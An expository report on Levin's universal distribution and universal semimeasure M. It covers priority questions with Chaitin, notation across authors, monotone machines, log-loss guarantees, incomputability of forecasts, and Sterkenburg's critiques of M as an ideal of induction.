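Levin introduced the universal distribution. His 1970 version was for sequences, and Zvonkin and Levin related its logarithm to a form of complexity, with an error of at most twice the logarithm of that complexity. In his dissertation of January 1971, Levin defined a version for single strings. He wrote p(x) for the smallest function, up to a constant, that an algorithm can approach from above and for which the sum of 2^(−p(x)) is at most 1. In this report's notation, p(x) is −log₂ m(x).

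Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)*, gave a new definition of the information one object carries about another. He later said that the universal distribution made this improvement possible. Péter Gács published related results that year on how much the information in x about y can differ from the information in y about x.

Chaitin submitted his paper in April 1974, presented it that October, revised it in December and published it in July 1975. He cited the 1970 survey but not Levin's new article, which probably came out after Chaitin's submission, since it appeared in the third issue of a quarterly journal. He also acknowledged that D. G. Willis knew some of the basic ideas in 1970.

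The dates are consistent with independent discovery, and Levin wrote in his 1984 paper that a number of his and Gács's results "were also found independently" by Chaitin. Gács credits self-delimiting complexity to Levin and, independently, to Chaitin and Claus-Peter Schnorr. Levin therefore has priority for the universal distribution, and he and Chaitin share the credit for connecting it with self-delimiting programs.

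Authors use conflicting notation, and K is the symbol most likely to mislead readers. Gács changed his symbols in 2021 to match common usage, but one theorem in his notes is still written in the old ones. In 1984, Levin used natural logarithms, so his values of K differ from values in bits by a constant factor.

| Source | Plain complexity | Prefix complexity | Universal distribution on strings |
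|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Vitányi | C | K | m |
| Zvonkin and Levin, 1970 | K | – | – |
| Levin, 1971 | K | p | 2^(−p) |
| Chaitin, 1975 | – | H | P |
| Levin, 1984 | – | K | m |
| Gács, before 2021 | K | H | m |

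## Extending the prior to sequences: Levin's universal semimeasure

The weight m(x) is the chance that a machine prints x and then halts, but a forecaster rarely has a finished string. The record 0101 is the start of a sequence that is still growing, and the forecaster wants to know how it continues.

The prior m is unsuited to predicting how a sequence continues, as a run of zeros shows. The weights of all finite strings total at most 1, so the weight of n zeros must tend to 0 as n grows, even though no sequence is easier to continue. Dividing the weight of n + 1 zeros by the weight of n zeros doesn't give a usable probability of another zero either, because the weight depends on the complexity of the number n and sometimes rises as n grows, which puts the ratio above 1. Adding up m over every finite string that begins with x would keep the ratio from exceeding 1, but the total for n zeros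 would still tend to 0.

### Monotone machines

Levin's solution was to drop the requirement that the machine halts. A monotone machine reads its input from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and can never take back a bit it has written. More input can therefore only lengthen the output. A universal monotone machine reads a self-delimiting code for some monotone machine and then runs that machine on the rest of the input. If coin flips supply the input, M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x:

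M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p for x.

A program p is minimal for x if the machine has read exactly p at the moment it writes the last bit of x.

Suppose a machine that prints zeros forever, whatever its input, has a 12-bit code. Then M gives a string of n zeros a weight of at least 1/4,096 for every n. The weight can't rise as the string gets longer or fall below that bound, so the predicted probability of another zero, which is the ratio of each weight to the one before, tends to 1. Zvonkin and Levin show that M stays above a positive constant along a sequence exactly when some program can generate that sequence.

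Other programs treat part of their input as random data. For the sequence that mixes coin flips with the digits of pi, a machine can alternate between copying one input bit and calculating one digit. Each copied bit then halves the weight, but calculating the digits of pi doesn't reduce it.

Levin also worked out the probability under M that a 1 follows a run of n zeros. For most n, it is about 1/n, to within a factor of order (log n)². It is higher when n has a short description, as a million does. Zvonkin and Levin warn against applying this to sunrises. If the Sun has risen for 10,000 years, the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow is not about 1 in 3,650,000, because we know more about the Sun than its record of rising.

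### Where the missing probability goes

A toy monotone machine shows how some of the probability disappears.

| Input begins with | Output | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… forever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0101… forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | 01, then nothing more | 1/8 |
| 111 | nothing | 1/8 |

The string 01 has weight 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Its continuation 010 has weight 1/4, and 011 has weight 0. The remaining 1/8 belongs to the program that falls silent after 01. In general,

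M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x),

and the difference is the chance that the machine prints x and never writes another bit. After 01, the toy machine's forecast is 2/3 for a 0 and nothing for a 1, with 1/3 missing. As with programs that never halt, no general method can identify the silent ones in advance.

On a universal machine, the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions always add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove this in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* with a program that runs the rest of its input as usual but stops after n output bits. Describing n takes K(n) bits, so the fraction of a string's probability lost after n bits is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)).

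### A weighted mixture of hypotheses

Levin also obtained the prior as a weighted mixture of hypotheses, like the one that gives m. The natural hypotheses for sequences are the computable measures, which are computable assignments with no missing probability, but no program can list them all.

The reason comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg gives a simple version. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence against it one bit at a time. At each step, we calculate the chances the predictor gives to 0 and 1 closely enough to find one that is below 0.51, and make that the next bit. This procedure is a program, so the sequence it generates is computable. But the predictor gives every bit a chance below 0.51, so it never learns the pattern. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable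 sequence.

If a program could list all computable measures, their mixture would be a computable predictor. It would also learn every computable sequence, because the measure that assigns that sequence probability 1 would be on the list with a positive weight. Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

Levin therefore enlarged the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list. The listing works as it did for m, except that the program checks each candidate's updates against the inequality above instead of against a total. If a candidate's estimate for 0 is 0.5 and it proposes 0.3 each for 00 and 01, the program holds their total to 0.5 until the estimate for 0 grows. This only delays the updates of a candidate that is a semimeasure. Any other candidate's values freeze while they still satisfy the inequality,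 so everything on the list is a semimeasure. The method doesn't work for measures, because a frozen candidate is usually missing some probability.

The mixture is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it dominates. Putnam's construction doesn't work against it, because a program that can only approximate the mixture from below can't determine which next bit has a probability below 0.51.

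### Two constructions, one class of priors

Every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν is the output distribution of some monotone machine. Levin's proof assigns each string x a part of the unit interval with total length ν(x), and places the parts for x0 and x1 inside the part for x. The machine reads its input as a point in the interval and prints the strings whose parts contain that point.

M is therefore already a mixture. A machine with a 12-bit code contributes its own semimeasure with weight 1/4,096, and together the machines cover the whole class. Wood and colleagues proved the converse by turning weights into codes. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for example, gets one code of 2 bits and another of 3 bits, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Earlier authors knew that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor, but Wood and colleagues showed that they give exactly the same class of priors.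 The only exception is the empty string, which has weight 1 on every monotone machine and less than 1 in every mixture.

The proof had a small gap. The machine it builds might not imitate every other machine, because its list could leave some out. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, closed the gap by inserting a universal machine into the list at a place where it produces the required semimeasure. He also showed that the weights can always be chosen to be computable and to add up to 1. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing the starting weights of a mixture.

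Some dominating semimeasures fall outside this class. Wood and colleagues alter a dominating semimeasure so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The result still dominates the same semimeasures up to a constant factor, but it can't be a mixture of the kind above. Such a mixture always includes a machine that prints nothing, so its probabilities for the first bit sum to less than 1.

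The coding theorem for strings doesn't carry over to sequences. For strings, −log₂ m(x) equals the length of the shortest program for x up to a constant. Gács treats −log₂ M(x) as a description complexity too, and Levin had conjectured that it equals the length of the shortest monotone program for x up to a constant. Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983). Levin's construction guarantees the total length of the part belonging to x, but that part may consist of many scattered pieces, and a short program needs one large piece. The gap between −log₂ M(x) and the shortest program length grows slowly, but no constant bounds it. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives an upper bound on the gap, equal to the complexity of the number −log₂ M(x) plus a constant.

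For prediction, the shortest program can't replace the sum over all programs. Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows that weighting each string by its shortest monotone program violates the semimeasure inequality. Along the all-zeros sequence, the shortest program eventually stops changing. From then on, adding a 0 leaves the weight unchanged, and adding a 1 gives a string that also has positive weight, so the two continuations together weigh more than the original string.

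### The guarantee

Log loss scores a forecast as −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit when q is 1/2, 2 bits when q is 1/4, and 0 when q is 1. The probabilities M gives to the successive bits of a string x multiply to M(x), so M's total loss on x is −log₂ M(x) bits.

Suppose a hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−10) in the mixture. Then M(x) is at least ν(x)/1,024, and taking logarithms gives

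−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + 10.

If the hypothesis loses 500,000 bits over a million forecasts, M loses at most 500,010. This bound holds for every string, with no assumption about where the data come from.

If the hypothesis correctly predicts every bit with certainty, its loss is zero and M(x) never falls below 1/1,024. Each time M gives the true next bit a chance of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. Eleven such forecasts would bring it down to 1/2,048 or less, so there can be at most ten. M can also learn the sequence 001100110011…, which the forecaster with three hypotheses could not. If a machine with a 30-bit code prints that sequence, M makes at most 30 forecasts that bad, though the bound doesn't limit when they occur.

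According to Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003), Solomonoff's central result is that M's forecasts converge rapidly to the true probabilities if a computable probability measure generates the data. They converge with probability 1, but convergence can fail on exceptional sequences.

### Computing the forecasts

M(x) can be approximated from below, but a forecast is the ratio M(x0)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the estimates improve. If the current estimates of M(x0) and M(x) are 1/8 and 1/4, the ratio is 1/2. If the estimate of M(x) then rises to 1/2, the ratio drops to 1/4, and it may go up again later if the estimate of M(x0) rises. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg has a shorter proof that resembles Putnam's.

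Suppose a program could approach M's forecasts from below. It could then write ones until it had confirmed that M gives the next 1 a chance above one half. This must happen eventually, because that chance approaches one as the run of ones continues. The program could then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give each of its infinitely many zeros a chance below one half. The guarantee allows only finitely many such forecasts on a computable sequence, so the program can't exist.

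The forecasts are computable only in the limit. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Enlarging the class of predictors again, to all those computable in the limit, doesn't help, because Putnam's argument applies at that level and at every similar level above it.

Solomonoff proposed restoring the missing probability by normalisation, which divides each forecast by the sum of the forecasts for 0 and 1. On the toy machine, this raises the forecast of a 0 after 01 from 2/3 to 1. Normalising never lowers a forecast, so the log-loss guarantee still holds. But the normalised prior is no longer lower semicomputable, only computable in the limit. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts a prior of that kind should not use a plain mixture of all measures computable in the limit.

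He makes a similar argument against M itself. Solomonoff's 1964 article already included a mixture of all computable measures. This mixture is not computable, but it learns every computable sequence, has no missing probability, and rests on the more natural assumption that a computable measure generates the data. Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg replies that if binary sequences can encode any prediction problem, they can encode that possibility too.

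These objections do not affect the log-loss bound, but they weaken the claim that M is a method of prediction. Zvonkin and Levin had already written in 1970 that M's incomputability was an obstacle to using it as a foundation for statistics.

### The dispute over M as an ideal

Defenders reply that nobody has to run M. In 1997 Solomonoff called it "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", and Hutter considers it eligible as a universal predictor when the true source is unknown. On this view, practical methods approximate M by limiting the number of computing steps, and the approximation improves as the limit rises.

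Sterkenburg answers that this standard excludes nothing. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that imitates only that predictor within the step limit, so every existing method counts as an approximation of some version of M. An approximation also loses the universality that made M attractive, since no computable predictor is universal.

The choice of machine also affects the guarantee. A hypothesis with a 10-bit code on one machine may need 10,000 bits on another, where the bound barely constrains the first 10,000 forecasts. The usual defence is that different versions of M come to agree as data accumulate. Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that Sven Neth posed in 2023. Defenders answer the objection that M is incomputable by using a computable approximation, but computable approximations based on different machines need not converge to the same forecasts. Defenders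 who use one therefore can't also appeal to convergence to answer the objection about machine dependence. The dilemma is serious for anyone who offers M as practical guidance, but it doesn't affect M as a purely mathematical object.

*Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) shows how precise an approximation must be in a related method, which at each step picks the measure that minimises the length of its description plus its log loss so far. The total expected squared error stays finite for every computable source if the chosen measure's score is always within a fixed number of bits of the best, but it can be infinite if the score need only be within a fixed percentage, because the permitted gap then grows with the data. Putnam's argument implies, however, that no algorithm can meet the fixed-bit standard over all computable measures, since the result would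 be a computable universal predictor.

M's connection to Occam's razor is also disputed. M appears to favour simplicity because a fair coin makes short inputs more probable than long ones, but Sterkenburg proves that many other random sources produce exactly the same class of priors. For example, every version of M can also be generated by giving a suitable universal machine the flips of a coin that lands on 0 nine times in ten. This coin produces ten zeros with probability 0.35 and a single 1 with probability 0.1, so a long input can be more probable than a short one. Sterkenburg concludes that M's success comes from dominance and that simplicity adds nothing to the explanation.

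The theorem still leaves a preference for short descriptions, however. Sterkenburg also shows that every version of M has a form in which the weight of the i-th hypothesis is at least a constant times 2^(−K(i)), so no version can underweight simple hypotheses by more than a constant factor. But the constant can be large enough that some versions give any finite number of complicated hypotheses more weight than simple ones, so the preference gives little guidance in a particular case.

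Researchers have nevertheless used M as an ideal for machine learning. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression program can shorten, and they noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) extends M from single sequences to training datasets by putting a prior over universal machines, and proves that this yields the same class of priors. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects M to Bayesian models with continuous parameters by building a single monotone machine that reproduces the probability such a model gives to the data, to within a factor of about 5.2. M's total log loss therefore exceeds the model's by at most a constant. Sterkenburg accepts that Mingard and colleagues' finding may be significant,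 but objects to treating one compression program as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity. Every learning method that a computer can run makes assumptions that suit only some data, and he thinks researchers would learn more by identifying those assumptions.
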